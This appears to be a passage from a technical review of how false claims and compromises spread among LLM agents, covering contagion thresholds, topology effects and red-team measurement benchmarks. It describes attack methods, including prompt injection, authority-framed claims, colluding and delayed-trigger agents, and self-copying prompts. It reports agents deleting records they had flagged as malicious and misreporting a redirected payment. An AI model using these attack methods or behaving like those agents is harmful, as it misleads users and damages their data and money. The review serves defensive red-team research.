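In a mesh, every agent reads every other, so ρ is the number of other agents. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a five-agent mesh, which had a growth factor of about 2.5 per round. Extrapolating those values to a six-agent mesh, where ρ = 5, would give a growth factor of 0.975 + 0.37 × 5, or about 2.8.

Growth this fast can't last in a small group. Starting from one compromised agent, a factor of 2.8 would give about eight after two rounds, which is more agents than the team has. The full equation accounts for the shrinking number of agents left to persuade, and gives average coverage (the share of agents that have adopted the claim) of 47%, 80% and 95% after one, two and three rounds.

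The ratio βρ(A)/δ plays the same role as loop gain. An agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so the ratio is the average number of new adoptions each adoption leads to before the agent drops the claim. If β were 0.01 and δ were 0.1 in the six-agent mesh, the ratio would be 0.5 and a single seed would lead to two adoptions in all, including the first. The threshold is a standard result about epidemics on networks. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives it by adding up every path an infection could take from one case. This sum becomes infinite at the threshold, as 1/(1 − g) does when g reaches 1.

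When a system contains different kinds of agents, a compromise can grow across the whole system even if it would die out within each kind alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two classes, using illustrative figures rather than measurements. Each compromised agent in the first class compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own class and 0.40 in the second. Each one in the second class compromises 0.45 in its own class and 0.55 in the first. The compromise would die out in either class alone, but it grows in the combined system because the matrix of these four numbers has a spectral radius of 1.092, which is above 1. With controls that reduce all four numbers, the spectral radius falls to 0.381 and the compromise dies out.

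### A one-way chain with 92% coverage

In a strictly one-way chain, each multiplication by A moves the claim one place along until it passes the end, so ρ(A) is 0. The growth factor is then 1 − δ, which can't exceed 1, so according to the threshold the claim shouldn't grow. Yet Xie and colleagues report final coverage of 92% in the setting they call layered.

The paper's appendix shows that the layered setting is a one-way chain of five agents, with links only from each one to the next, so no agent could send the claim back. The table below gives the fitted values for all four of the paper's settings, with ρ and the growth factor worked out from the links in the appendix.

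| Setting | Who reads whom | ρ(A) | β | δ | Early growth factor | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The hub reads four agents, and they read the hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | As in the chain, but each agent also has a 30% chance of reading the one after it | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.98 to 2.45 | 82% |
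| Mesh | Everyone reads everyone else | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% |

The high coverage can be explained without a loop because the chain has only four steps, the fitted chance of success at each is high, and agents almost never drop what they've picked up. Earlier agents still count towards coverage after they pass the seed on. The spectral radius indicates whether growth could sustain itself indefinitely, but a seed in a short chain only has to reach the end. A one-way tree also has a spectral radius of 0, yet if every agent has three readers who all adopt the claim, the claim reaches 3, then 9, then 27 new agents, and so on until the tree ends.

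Wide spread therefore doesn't prove feedback. The chain with random return links had lower coverage than the strict chain, although each setting had only 20 trials and the paper doesn't report which return links were drawn.

A high spectral radius doesn't prove feedback either. Suppose two agents read each other and never drop a claim once they adopt it. The return link raises ρ from 0 to 1 but doesn't affect the spread, because the agent that started with the claim can't adopt it again. The contagion model treats adoption as all or nothing, so it can't represent the research agent becoming surer of the audit each time the claim comes back. In this model, a return path matters only if it leads an agent that has dropped the claim to adopt it again. This rarely happens when δ is as low as 0.025, so the rapid spread in the mesh is mostly due to how many agents read each message.

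### What goes into the matrix

The spectral radius also depends on how agents make contact, which a diagram of the agents doesn't show. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that the threshold changes with the contact pattern. In the six-agent mesh, the growth factor is about 2.8 if each agent reads all five others every round. If each instead reads one of the others at random, the effective spectral radius falls from 5 to 1 and the growth factor to about 1.3.

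*Contagion Networks* (2026) sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so its matrix has ones along the diagonal. This makes the spectral radius at least 1, and in a fully connected group any positive influence between agents pushes it higher. A value just above 1 would therefore be a poor reason for alarm. The paper acknowledges that subtracting the self-influence would give a more conventional threshold.

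The connections between agents can also change over time. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models the spread of made-up claims with a matrix that can differ from round to round, but gives its threshold, a spectral radius below 1, only for a matrix that stays the same. If the reviewing agent reads the research agent's notes on Monday and the research agent reads the approved file on Tuesday, the claim returns to the research agent over the two days. A matrix built from either day's messages alone has only one-way links and a spectral radius of 0, so it does not show this loop.

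The model in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* also allows for new false claims in every round. If agents keep producing them and the spectral radius is below 1, the total settles at a level above zero. This level is higher when the spectral radius is closer to 1.

### How far can we trust the threshold?

Xie and colleagues' formula treats each attempt to pass on the claim as independent of the others. At β = 0.37, it predicts that an agent that reads output from one compromised agent will adopt the claim 37% of the time, and that an agent that reads output from five will adopt it 90% of the time. If all five repeat the same argument and the agent has already rejected it, the true rate could be much lower than 90%.

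It could also be higher. Qu and colleagues found that unanimous peers were far more persuasive than divided ones. If agents can resist one peer but not several who agree, a claim planted in a single agent will die out, while the same claim planted in several agents at once will take over. The threshold would then be falsely reassuring, because it applies only when very few agents have adopted the claim.

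Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake together. Suppose one compromised agent sends a claim to five others, each with a 37% chance of adopting it. If they decide independently, there's a 10% chance that none of them adopts it. If they all accept it or all reject it, that chance is 63%. The average number of new adoptions is 1.85 either way, so the growth factor is the same.

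Averages can mislead in small groups even if the attempts are independent. In a six-agent mesh with β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the growth factor is 1.05, so the claim grows on average. But in about 41% of runs, the first agent would drop it before passing it to anyone.

The growth factor is also hard to check against Xie and colleagues' data. It describes the period when few agents have adopted the claim, but in a group of five, one agent is 20% of the total. Their fit also starts every agent at the same probability, the average coverage in the first round, instead of starting the seeded agent at 1 and the others at 0. In a chain, the first agent reads no other agent, so its probability in the model can only fall from that starting value. This makes the chain's β of 0.92 an unreliable measure of how often one agent persuades the next.

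These fits used a random, meaningless codeword as the seed and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact codeword. The fitted β therefore measures how often agents copy the codeword, which is closer to mentioning a claim than to adopting it.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of real attacks, where its typical error was about 17 percentage points of coverage, compared with about 4 points for the codeword in the mesh. The fitted β varied even between frameworks (software for connecting agents) that used the same arrangement, from 0.22 in one star to 0.47 in another. β probably also depends on wording, since malicious claims usually failed when stated plainly but usually succeeded when presented as company policy.

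The fits can't reliably separate β from δ. Xie and colleagues' defence should lower β by blocking unverified claims and raise δ by prompting corrections. With it, the fitted β fell as expected, but the fitted δ also fell, from about 0.1 to 0. Slow spread leaves few adoptions to reverse, so the data may contain little information about δ. This seems more plausible than the defence stopping agents from correcting themselves.

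The defended runs were still above the threshold, with βρ(A) exceeding δ by 0.07 to 0.15, but final coverage was only 4–18%, compared with 76–80% without the defence. At a margin of 0.15, the number of compromised agents grows by 15% per round and doubles in about five rounds. For a task that lasts only a few rounds, the speed of growth can therefore matter more than whether the system is above the threshold. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

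## Which arrangements of agents spread a compromise furthest?

A compromise spreads furthest from an agent that all the others read, especially if they read no other agent. In a star, that agent is the hub. An attacker who controls the hub doesn't need a feedback loop, because every other agent gets a false claim directly from it. Loops matter more when the attacker starts at the edge of the group and relies on honest agents to pass the claim on.

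The question dates back to at least 2024, when the NetSafe study tested how a group's safety depends on its topology. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places NetSafe among work that explains why some groups contain a failure and others don't. Experiments since NetSafe have measured the difference.

### One outdated notice in six frameworks

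Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. They put one false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. They counted the agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. The exception was LangChain, a four-agent chain with average adoption of 89.2%. We'd expect about that average if each handover succeeded 92% of the time and a failed handover ended the spread. Adoption would then have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, and the paper reports 22.1. So the notice probably reached every agent in most LangChain runs and stopped early in a few.

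The arrangements differed more in how fast the notice spread. In the chains, it moved forward one agent at a time. In LangGraph, a star, it had reached most of the team by the second message. In the two meshes, where all agents read a shared conversation, it reached most of the team within three messages.

Several of these teams included a reviewer, but that didn't stop the spread. In a chain, the reviewer comes last and sees only what earlier agents produced, so it may find the same false notice in the plan, the design and the code. Even if the reviewer had rejected the notice, adoption would have been 75%, because the other three agents had already adopted it.

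MetaGPT, the other chain, has no loop because its work only moves forward, and it still reached 100%. The stars and meshes have return paths, but Xie and colleagues didn't test them without those paths, so we can't tell whether the loops contributed.

These results show what happens once the first agent is thoroughly compromised. Language models tend to treat their standing instructions as authoritative, so the first agent was likely to accept the notice. Because five frameworks reached 100%, the experiment can't rank them by how far a claim spreads.

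### Hubs and leaves

In the two star frameworks, the notice spread much further from the hub than from a leaf. Xie and colleagues found 100% adoption in both frameworks when they planted it in the hub, but 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they planted it in a leaf.

How far a compromise spreads depends on which agents read each other's output. In CrewAI, a manager assigns tasks to workers and combines their replies before assigning more. Workers mostly don't see what other workers wrote. A false claim from the manager therefore reaches every worker in the next round of tasks, but the manager has to accept a worker's false claim before it spreads to the others. LangGraph's supervisor has a similar role, and it also decides which worker acts next.

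The leaf results are strangely low, because one compromised worker in a team of four is already 25% of the agents. Either the paper's count excludes the seeded worker, or that worker often failed to repeat the notice, perhaps because the supervisor never called on it. If the worker rarely spoke, the low figure is weak evidence that the hub would have filtered out the claim.

Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between hub and leaf seeds to the principal eigenvector of the matrix of connections, which describes how early growth is distributed among the agents. For a star of four agents, the eigenvector predicts that a seed in the hub is √3, or about 1.7, times as effective as one in a leaf. The measured ratios were 10.3 in LangGraph and 6.3 in CrewAI. The theory predicts the right direction, but most of the gap must come from something else, such as how the hub treats messages from the leaves.

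### One stubborn agent

Abedini and colleagues compared positions for the attacker using the ten-round discussions from their test of the persuasion model. Each group had six agents, all running on the same model, and the attacker was prompted to argue harder whenever the others disagreed. The researchers took 100 questions from a test of common sense and 100 from a test of choosing the right software tool. They measured how often the attacker turned an honest agent's correct answer into a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right without an attacker.

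On average, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 33% in a mesh and 24% from a leaf. For each model, the table averages the paper's results over both question sets and four combinations of personality traits that the prompts gave the honest agents.

| Model | Attacker at the hub | Attacker in a mesh | Attacker at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
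| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |

The three positions rank in the same order for every model, but the gaps between them vary widely. GPT-5 mini resisted the attacker in a mesh but usually gave in when the attacker was the only agent it received messages from. Ministral-3-14B gave in more than half the time wherever the attacker was.

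The persuasion model from the previous section predicts the same order. With the weights used there (0.1 on an honest agent's correct starting belief and 0.9 split equally among the agents it reads), an attacker at the hub moves the leaves to 0.90. In a mesh of six, the honest agents settle at 0.64. If the attacker is a leaf, the hub settles at 0.51 and the other leaves at 0.46.

In the mesh, the compromise's spread depends heavily on feedback between honest agents. If each honest agent saw the others fixed at 0, it would stop at 0.18 instead of 0.64. The most damaging arrangement in these experiments is a one-way broadcast from an attacker at the hub. It involves no feedback between honest agents, because the leaves read only the attacker and the attacker ignores them.

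Abedini and colleagues conclude that stars have a lower safety margin than meshes, but this depends on whether the attacker can choose its position. An attacker that lands on one of the six agents at random gets the hub one time in six. Its average success in the star would be about 31%, close to the 33% in the mesh. The star would still be worse for GPT-5 mini, at 15% compared with 9% in the mesh, but better for Gemini 3 Flash, at 50% compared with 66%. A star concentrates the risk in one agent, which helps if that agent can be made hard to reach.

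#### From a leaf to the whole group

In one of the paper's examples, a group of agents running on Gemini 3 Flash had to pick a tool for sending a text message. All five honest agents started with the correct choice, SMS_v2. The attacker, a leaf, argued that that tool's name was a trap and that the right tool was petFood. The hub switched after one round and the remaining leaves after two.

Everyone then stuck to petFood until the tenth round, and the honest agents cited the group's agreement as a reason. Most of that agreement came from them, so they were treating their own output as support. This looks like real feedback, but the attacker kept arguing throughout, so one example isn't enough to separate its influence from theirs.

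#### Agreeable agents

Abedini and colleagues also varied how agreeable the honest agents were, and the effect depended on which agents they could hear from. (The paper's results table calls this trait "stubbornness", but it seems to mean agreeableness, judging from the prompts and the pattern of results.) When the attacker was at the hub, GPT-OSS-120B agents with high agreeableness gave in 90–99% of the time, compared with 15–31% for those with medium agreeableness. In a mesh, the highly agreeable agents gave in less often, 2–8% of the time compared with 10–18%. This is probably because agreeable agents follow the majority, and in a mesh the majority started out correct.

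This didn't protect every model. In a mesh of Gemini 3 Flash agents, the attacker's success rose from 16–63% with medium agreeableness to 88–97% with high agreeableness. The attacker did worse when the honest agents argued more forcefully. On the common-sense questions, raising their persuasiveness from low to medium cut the attacker's success from 63% to 25% in a mesh of moderately agreeable Gemini agents.

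The attacker was both highly stubborn and highly persuasive in all of these comparisons, so they don't show which trait caused the damage.

#### Larger and mixed groups

In the five model families that Abedini and colleagues tested, the attacker was generally less successful in groups of eight agents than in groups of four. The difference was smallest when the attacker was at the hub. In the persuasion model, a hub attacker moves the leaves to 0.90 whether there are five or five hundred, because each leaf reads only the hub. In a mesh, adding honest agents reduces the attacker's influence only if agents then give the attacker less of their attention. If they each keep giving it a fifth, the honest agents stay at 0.64 however many there are.

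Real systems often combine models from different companies, and Abedini and colleagues leave such groups to future work. Their persuasion model does suggest putting the most resistant agent at the hub. Suppose the attacker is a leaf and the hub puts a weight of 0.7 on its starting belief, while the honest leaves still put 0.1 on theirs. The honest leaves then settle at about 0.07 instead of 0.46. They would reach the same 0.07 if all four of them were that resistant and the hub stayed as it was. One resistant agent at the hub would therefore protect the leaves as well as four resistant leaves would, provided the attacker can't take over the hub itself. This prediction still needs a test with real models.

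### How the claim is framed

The way a claim is presented can matter more than the arrangement of agents. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues added a single message to the conversation without changing the agents' standing instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the false claim ended up in the team's final product. The tasks were data analysis, multi-step mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and framing.

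In most settings, a bare false claim almost always failed. The main exception was MetaGPT on the mathematics problems, where the claim succeeded in 46.7% of runs. The researchers then presented the claim with an appeal to authority or as a security warning. The ranges below cover the three kinds of task, and the third column repeats the results for the outdated notice.

| Framework | Arrangement | Agents that adopted the notice | Attacks that succeeded, appeal to authority | Attacks that succeeded, security warning |
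|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 85.0–96.7% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 98.3–100% | 76.7–96.7% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95.0–100% | 98.3–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 31.7–51.7% | 33.3–46.7% |

CrewAI is a partial exception. It is a star like LangGraph, but the same attacks succeeded less than half as often in most cases. Xie and colleagues suggest that the frameworks differ in how they coordinate agents and route messages. CrewAI's agents all adopted the notice when it was in the hub's instructions, so its advantage may be in keeping an outside message from taking hold in the first place.

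The experiment with the notice and the one with the framed claims also used different claims and measured different outcomes, since an agent can adopt a claim that never reaches the final product. We therefore can't subtract one column from another to get the effect of the injection method.

### Is a late correction more likely to fail?

A false claim should be harder to correct once agents have built on it, because the correction contradicts everything that depends on the claim. Xie and colleagues call this "consensus inertia". They corrected the agents at different steps and counted the rounds of polluted output up to the correction. The count was 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

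These numbers would rise even if every correction worked instantly, because a team that relies on a false claim for longer produces more output based on it. The corrections also went to different agents, an architect at steps 2 and 6 and a quality-assurance engineer at step 4, so timing wasn't the only thing that changed. The paper's conclusion mentions "decreasing reversibility of late corrections", but the paper doesn't report how often a correction failed.

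When a compromise is corrected late, someone still has to find and redo the polluted work. In the persuasion model, how much harder the agents also become to convince depends on whether they have some attachment to their correct starting beliefs. In the earlier group of two honest agents and one attacker, the honest agents read only each other once the attacker goes silent. If they have some attachment, they always recover. Their belief in the false claim takes 15 rounds to fall below 0.1 if the attacker stops after one round, and 20 if it stops after their beliefs have settled. If they have no attachment, they keep whatever belief they held when the attacker stopped, so every round of delay does permanent damage.

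In their work on memory stores, Chen and colleagues found that the timing of verified records mattered more than the number. This is the closest experimental evidence, and it supports early correction, but it concerns a single agent reading its own records. A direct test would be to give the same correction to the same agent at different times and count how many teams recover.

### Do the rankings hold elsewhere?

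Other studies disagree about which arrangement is most dangerous. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) held the agents' roles fixed and varied who communicated with whom. With the model Qwen3-VL, the star was the riskiest, scoring 37% on the paper's main measure of risk, compared with 20–21% for the chain and mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh was the riskiest at 36%, and the others scored 26–35%. GPT-5.4 never scored above 3%, so the arrangement could make little difference.

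*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared leaks of secrets in a star, a mesh and a two-level hierarchy, each with seven agents. Secrets spread differently from false claims because a single disclosure is enough to expose them, but the ranking of the arrangements also depended on the model and the framework. Adding agents did not always increase exposure.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how many messages the attacker sends. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* points out that adding a link increases the sender's total influence unless the other links carry less. In a mesh of six agents, an attacker addresses five others every round, while an attacker at a leaf of a star addresses one. Comparing the two therefore varies both the pattern of connections and the number of messages the attacker sends.

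The cleanest way to isolate a loop's effect would be to add one return link to a chain and change nothing else. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads between agents, comes close with a chain of five agents and a cycle in which the fifth agent's answer goes back to the first. But the final decision moves from the fifth agent in the chain to the first agent in the cycle, which decides after revising its earlier answer. A difference in the final answers could therefore come from the return link, the extra step or the change of decision-maker. The answer also goes round the cycle only once, so the test can show that it affects the first agent but not that the effect keeps growing.

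## How do red teams simulate and measure amplification?

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. To measure amplification, it runs the same task twice from the same starting state, once clean and once with a seed, and compares what each agent did to see how far the seed's effects spread. To find out whether a loop contributed, the team also has to repeat the seeded run with the return path cut. The main published benchmarks leave out this step.

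### Setting up a paired run

The team first maps which agents read which outputs, including files and memory. In the briefing example, the most important link runs from the notes file back to the research agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run their own agents, suggests breaking a typical task into steps to find where one agent's failure would affect others. It also advises testing the agents in exactly the form the organisation will use, because a reworded prompt or a new tool in effect creates a different agent.

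The team then chooses a seed and an entry point. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) sorts malicious seeds into instructions hidden in ordinary data, tool calls with a harmful command added, and text that makes a lasting change to an agent's role. It also recommends testing agents individually to see whether a failure comes from one weak agent or only appears when agents interact.

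The clean run and the attacked run have to start from the same state. *HARP* (Harm Amplification through Role Perturbation; Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) resets a simulated bank's database before every run, so that a transfer in the clean run can't change the balances in the attacked one. The briefing team's notes file also has to be reset between runs. But within a run, the file has to carry over from one briefing to the next, or the research agent will never read its own approved claims.

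The logs should cover every message, tool call, memory read and memory write. Rahman and colleagues also keep a record, hidden from the agents, of each change the attack makes. They estimate that the final answer masked the manipulation in 94–98% of cases when the system had no defence. In one example, a user asked for a risk check before sending $3,875 to a particular account. The customer's file gave a medium risk rating, which should have stopped the transfer, but the risk agent reported a low one. The customer service agent then sent the money to a different account and told the user it had gone to the right one.

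Scoring each agent separately also catches compromises that a final safeguard would hide. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor, with an authorisation check on what the executor can do. Such a check can block a harmful action after an attacker has fooled the agents, so the paper measures compromise both at the attacked agent (the "judgment bypass rate") and at the final action. Measuring at both points matters even more in a loop, because a blocked action can still leave a false entry in the notes for the next round.

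Much of the log is text, so red teams often use another language model to score it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking its scores against a human-labelled sample, and repeating the check whenever the tasks, connections or underlying models change. For the false audit, the sample should include notes that mention the audit only to reject it, since a poor scoring model would count those as adoption.

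Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt, so one pair of runs proves little. The team needs many pairs, including some in which both runs are clean. The clean pairs show how much the agents' behavior varies between runs by chance.

Finally, it helps to remove the seed partway through and keep the system running. If the vendor deletes the false claim from its page and the research agent keeps becoming more confident in the audit, something inside the system must be sustaining that confidence. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

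### Counting compromised agents

The first simulations of self-copying attacks mostly showed that such attacks were possible. In 2024, Prompt Infection and Agent Smith showed malicious content spreading from one agent to others. In Prompt Infection, that content was a prompt that copied itself between agents like a computer virus. A later attack, CORBA, which Jing and colleagues place last in this line of attacks, spreads a pattern that blocks agents from useful work. AgentWorm, also later, spreads through agents' stored state and actions as well as their messages.

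Sharma and colleagues proposed measuring such attacks with an amplification factor, α, which is the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects. If α is above 1, the attack can keep growing, as in the contagion model. They also proposed recording the total number of compromised agents, the longest chain of infections, and the number of agents compromised before the system detects the attack. They outlined four test scenarios, including one in which a false diagnosis passes through a team of medical agents, but did not run them.

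The factor only works as a warning if the team measures it early. Suppose one compromised agent infects the other four agents in a mesh. At that point α is 4. But over the whole attack, five compromised agents caused four new infections, an average of 0.8. If an attack starts with one agent, ends with B agents compromised, and each new infection has a single source, the average over the whole attack is (B − 1)/B, which is always below 1.

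Like the contagion model, α also can't register an agent growing surer of a claim it has already adopted.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks across education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a separate team of four agents for each field. The attacks include malicious instructions in the user's request or in a tool's output, false claims of authority, and agents that sabotage the work, contradict each other or collude. The researchers ran the benchmark on ten models, with agents that reported to a central coordinator, took turns in a fixed order, or chose who went next.

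For each case, they recorded whether the system refused immediately, refused after a delay, attempted the attack and failed, or succeeded. What an agent said did not reliably predict what it did. In one case, an agent flagged a request to delete every quiz record as potentially malicious and then deleted the records.

These scores show which attacks succeed, but not how far a compromise spreads between agents. Success rates did vary with how the agents were arranged. In the software framework AutoGen, malicious text in tool outputs succeeded 27.4% of the time, on average, with a central coordinator and 56.4% when agents took turns in a fixed cycle. The coordinator also plans the work and checks its progress, so the gap may not come from feedback in the cycle, where each agent eventually hears from others that have read its output.

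### Seven finance agents

HARP, which Rahman and colleagues published in May 2026, measures spread directly. Its simulated finance company has seven specialist agents for policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolio management. A router selects the specialists for each request. A decision engine then approves or rejects the request, and must reject it if a required specialist objects. All of them run on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models.

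The researchers tested four kinds of compromise:

- One specialist makes a harmful change, such as raising a stock price, lowering a risk rating or redirecting a payment.
- Several specialists make small changes that support one another.
- Several specialists read the same corrupted information but otherwise behave normally.
- An attack stays inactive for two requests and then acts on every third one.

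Each kind has three scenarios, and each scenario has 100 requests, half of which can trigger the attack. For every request, the researchers compare each agent's output in the attacked run with its output in the clean run. A set of rules scores changes in numbers, wording, names and accounts, approval or rejection, and blocking. Two AI judges also give scores, and the average of the three is that agent's "harm". Local harm is the total for the attacked agents, and global harm is the total for every agent that took part. The amplification is

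harm amplification = global harm / local harm

A separate impact score, from 0 to 1, measures how badly the whole run went. The table gives the results with no defence.

| Kind of compromise | Attack success | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Colluding specialists | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
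| Shared corrupted information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

(The amplification figures are averages of three scenarios, so they don't exactly match the ratio of the harm columns.)

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a single compromised specialist produces the strongest amplification but the lowest impact among compromised runs, at 0.18, compared with 0.04–0.06 in clean runs. The most damaging single-specialist attack was lowering the risk rating, which succeeded 88% of the time and had an amplification of 4.62. Later agents treated the rating as evidence about whether the request was legitimate, and a small change in a rating can turn a rejection into an approval.

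An attack counts as successful here if it made its change, no defence stopped it, and the system completed the task with a valid response. The definition doesn't separately require the money to reach the wrong account. This may partly explain why colluding agents succeeded 69% of the time here but usually less than 15% of the time in Kavathekar and colleagues' AutoGen tests, where a case could fail because only one of the colluding agents did its part.

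Shared corrupted information had the highest success rate, but only narrowly, with 106 successes in 150 attacked runs compared with 103 for collusion. The reported rates suggest that the delayed attack acted on only 16 or 17 requests in each scenario. Its success rates in the three scenarios were 19%, 63% and 100%, so the 60% average is a poor guide to how well delayed attacks work in general.

### What the amplification ratio counts

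Global harm includes local harm, so the ratio can't fall below 1, even if the other agents ignore the attack. A ratio of 1.4 means that the harm outside the attacked agents was 40% of the harm inside them. One value in the paper is 0.993, which the definition doesn't allow and which probably comes from inconsistent scoring.

The ratio also shrinks when the attacker starts with more agents. Suppose five agents take part and each one's output changes by 0.2. Amplification is 5 if the attacker controls one of them but about 1.7 if the attacker controls three, even though the agents behave identically in both cases. The high figure for one specialist and the lower figures for the other attacks fit this pattern. In the portfolio scenarios, where the attack targeted the two agents most involved in the work, amplification was between 1.00 and 1.09, perhaps because the attack had few other agents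 left to reach.

Subtracting local harm from global harm gives the harm that appeared in agents the attacker did not target. This was 0.65 for one compromised specialist, 0.35 for collusion, 0.44 for shared information and 0.34 for delayed attacks. The single specialist still has the highest figure, but its lead is much smaller, and attacking only one agent also leaves more untargeted agents in which harm can appear.

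Some of this harm may be due to chance. Two clean runs would differ in wording and perhaps in substance, and Rahman and colleagues don't report by how much. If four other agents took part and each differed from its clean run by about 0.16 at random, those differences would add up to the whole 0.65. The attacks clearly affected some outcomes, since impact was higher than in clean runs, but without comparing pairs of clean runs, it's hard to know how much of the amplification the attacks caused.

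The score can also count a good response as harm. If the fraud agent notices the tampering and recommends rejection, its output differs from the clean run, and the rule-based score goes up. A system whose agents flag an attack could then appear to amplify it more than one whose agents do nothing.

A similar problem affects comparisons between defences. IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence, checks each specialist's finished work and replaces suspicious output with a blocking message. In the stock-price scenario, it cut attack success from 44% to 6% and amplification from 3.44 to 1.52, but global harm stayed at 0.55. Amplification fell because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36, probably because a blocking message differs more from the clean answer than a slightly altered price does. The lower ratio did partly reflect a real improvement, since harm outside the attacked agent fell from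 0.39 to 0.19. But a reader who saw only the ratio would think the defence had more than halved total harm.

This amplification doesn't require a loop. A transfer must pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks in order before the decision engine can approve it, and customer service acts only after that. A false risk rating can therefore affect every later agent without returning to the risk agent. Adding another agent at the end would increase the amplification if that agent also relied on the rating.

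The experiment also prevents feedback from one request to the next. The researchers reset the database between runs, and only the counter that times the delayed attacks is meant to carry over. This makes the comparisons cleaner, but it also means a claim couldn't build up in shared records over several days, as the false audit does in the notes file.

### Cutting the return path

To isolate feedback, the red team repeats the seeded run with only the return path cut. When the research agent opens the notes file, it sees approved entries from a clean run instead of the current one. It has about as much to read as before, but sees no sign that the other agents approved the audit.

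The team should also cut the path in clean runs, because losing access to current notes might affect the research agent even without an attack. Suppose it measures how often the research agent ends up recording the audit as an established fact, and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| | Return path cut | Return path open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 2% | 4% |
| Seeded runs | 22% | 52% |
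| Effect of the seed | 20 points | 48 points |

The seed raises the rate by 20 points on its own and by 48 when the claim can return, so feedback accounts for the other 28. If the effects add up and the loop has had time to settle, these figures also give a rough estimate of the loop gain, g. Feedback multiplies the original effect by 1/(1 − g), so g is 1 − 20/48, or about 0.58.

About 40 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a gap this large between the two kinds of seeded run. If the rate rose only from 22% to 32%, the team would need about 300 of each. A team would probably miss a modest feedback effect with HARP's 50 attacked requests per scenario, and certainly could with the 16 or 17 in its delayed attacks.

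Editing what an agent reads can change its behaviour regardless of what information the edit removes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) controls for this with a sham edit, which rewrites the context but keeps the information under test. The study replayed recorded steps to test whether a statement in one agent's output depended on particular earlier statements. The statement appeared 95.8% of the time with the original context, 96.0% after a sham edit, and 2.1% after the researchers removed the earlier statements, so the editing itself had almost no effect. The replays tested individual links between agents, but a red team could use the same control when it cuts a loop.

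Chance differences between runs also complicate measurement, because changing one step can change every later one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for this by regenerating a step many times with the same model and comparing the range of outcomes. This can help find the step at which a claim became established.

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) comes close to the full test. The study plants an error in one answer from a model with a memory, then controls two ways the error can return. The memory and the process that generates the next question can each record either the wrong answer or a matched correct one. This gives four versions of the conversation, in which the error returns through memory, the next question, both or neither. In the briefing example, the false audit might return through the notes file or through a follow-up question from the writing agent, so cutting one path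 would leave the other open. The study tests a conversation with one model, so it would need adapting for a team of agents.

Loops through public information are harder to break because agents can encounter the same claim in many places. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gives its agents private memories and lets them publish articles to a shared, searchable web. It removes information channels to study both the loop through the articles and the agents' memories. The two need separate treatment because an agent that can no longer find its own article may still remember the claim.

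What a red team counts can even change whether a feedback loop appears to strengthen or weaken a false claim. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) compared language models with and without generated text circulating back to them. Recirculation made complete false claims more common, but the models endorsed them less explicitly and could repeat them in cautious or attributed language. A red team that searched its logs for the false audit would call this amplification, while one that counted only the agents relying on the audit might find that the loop had weakened the claim.

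## What has happened in live networks of agents?

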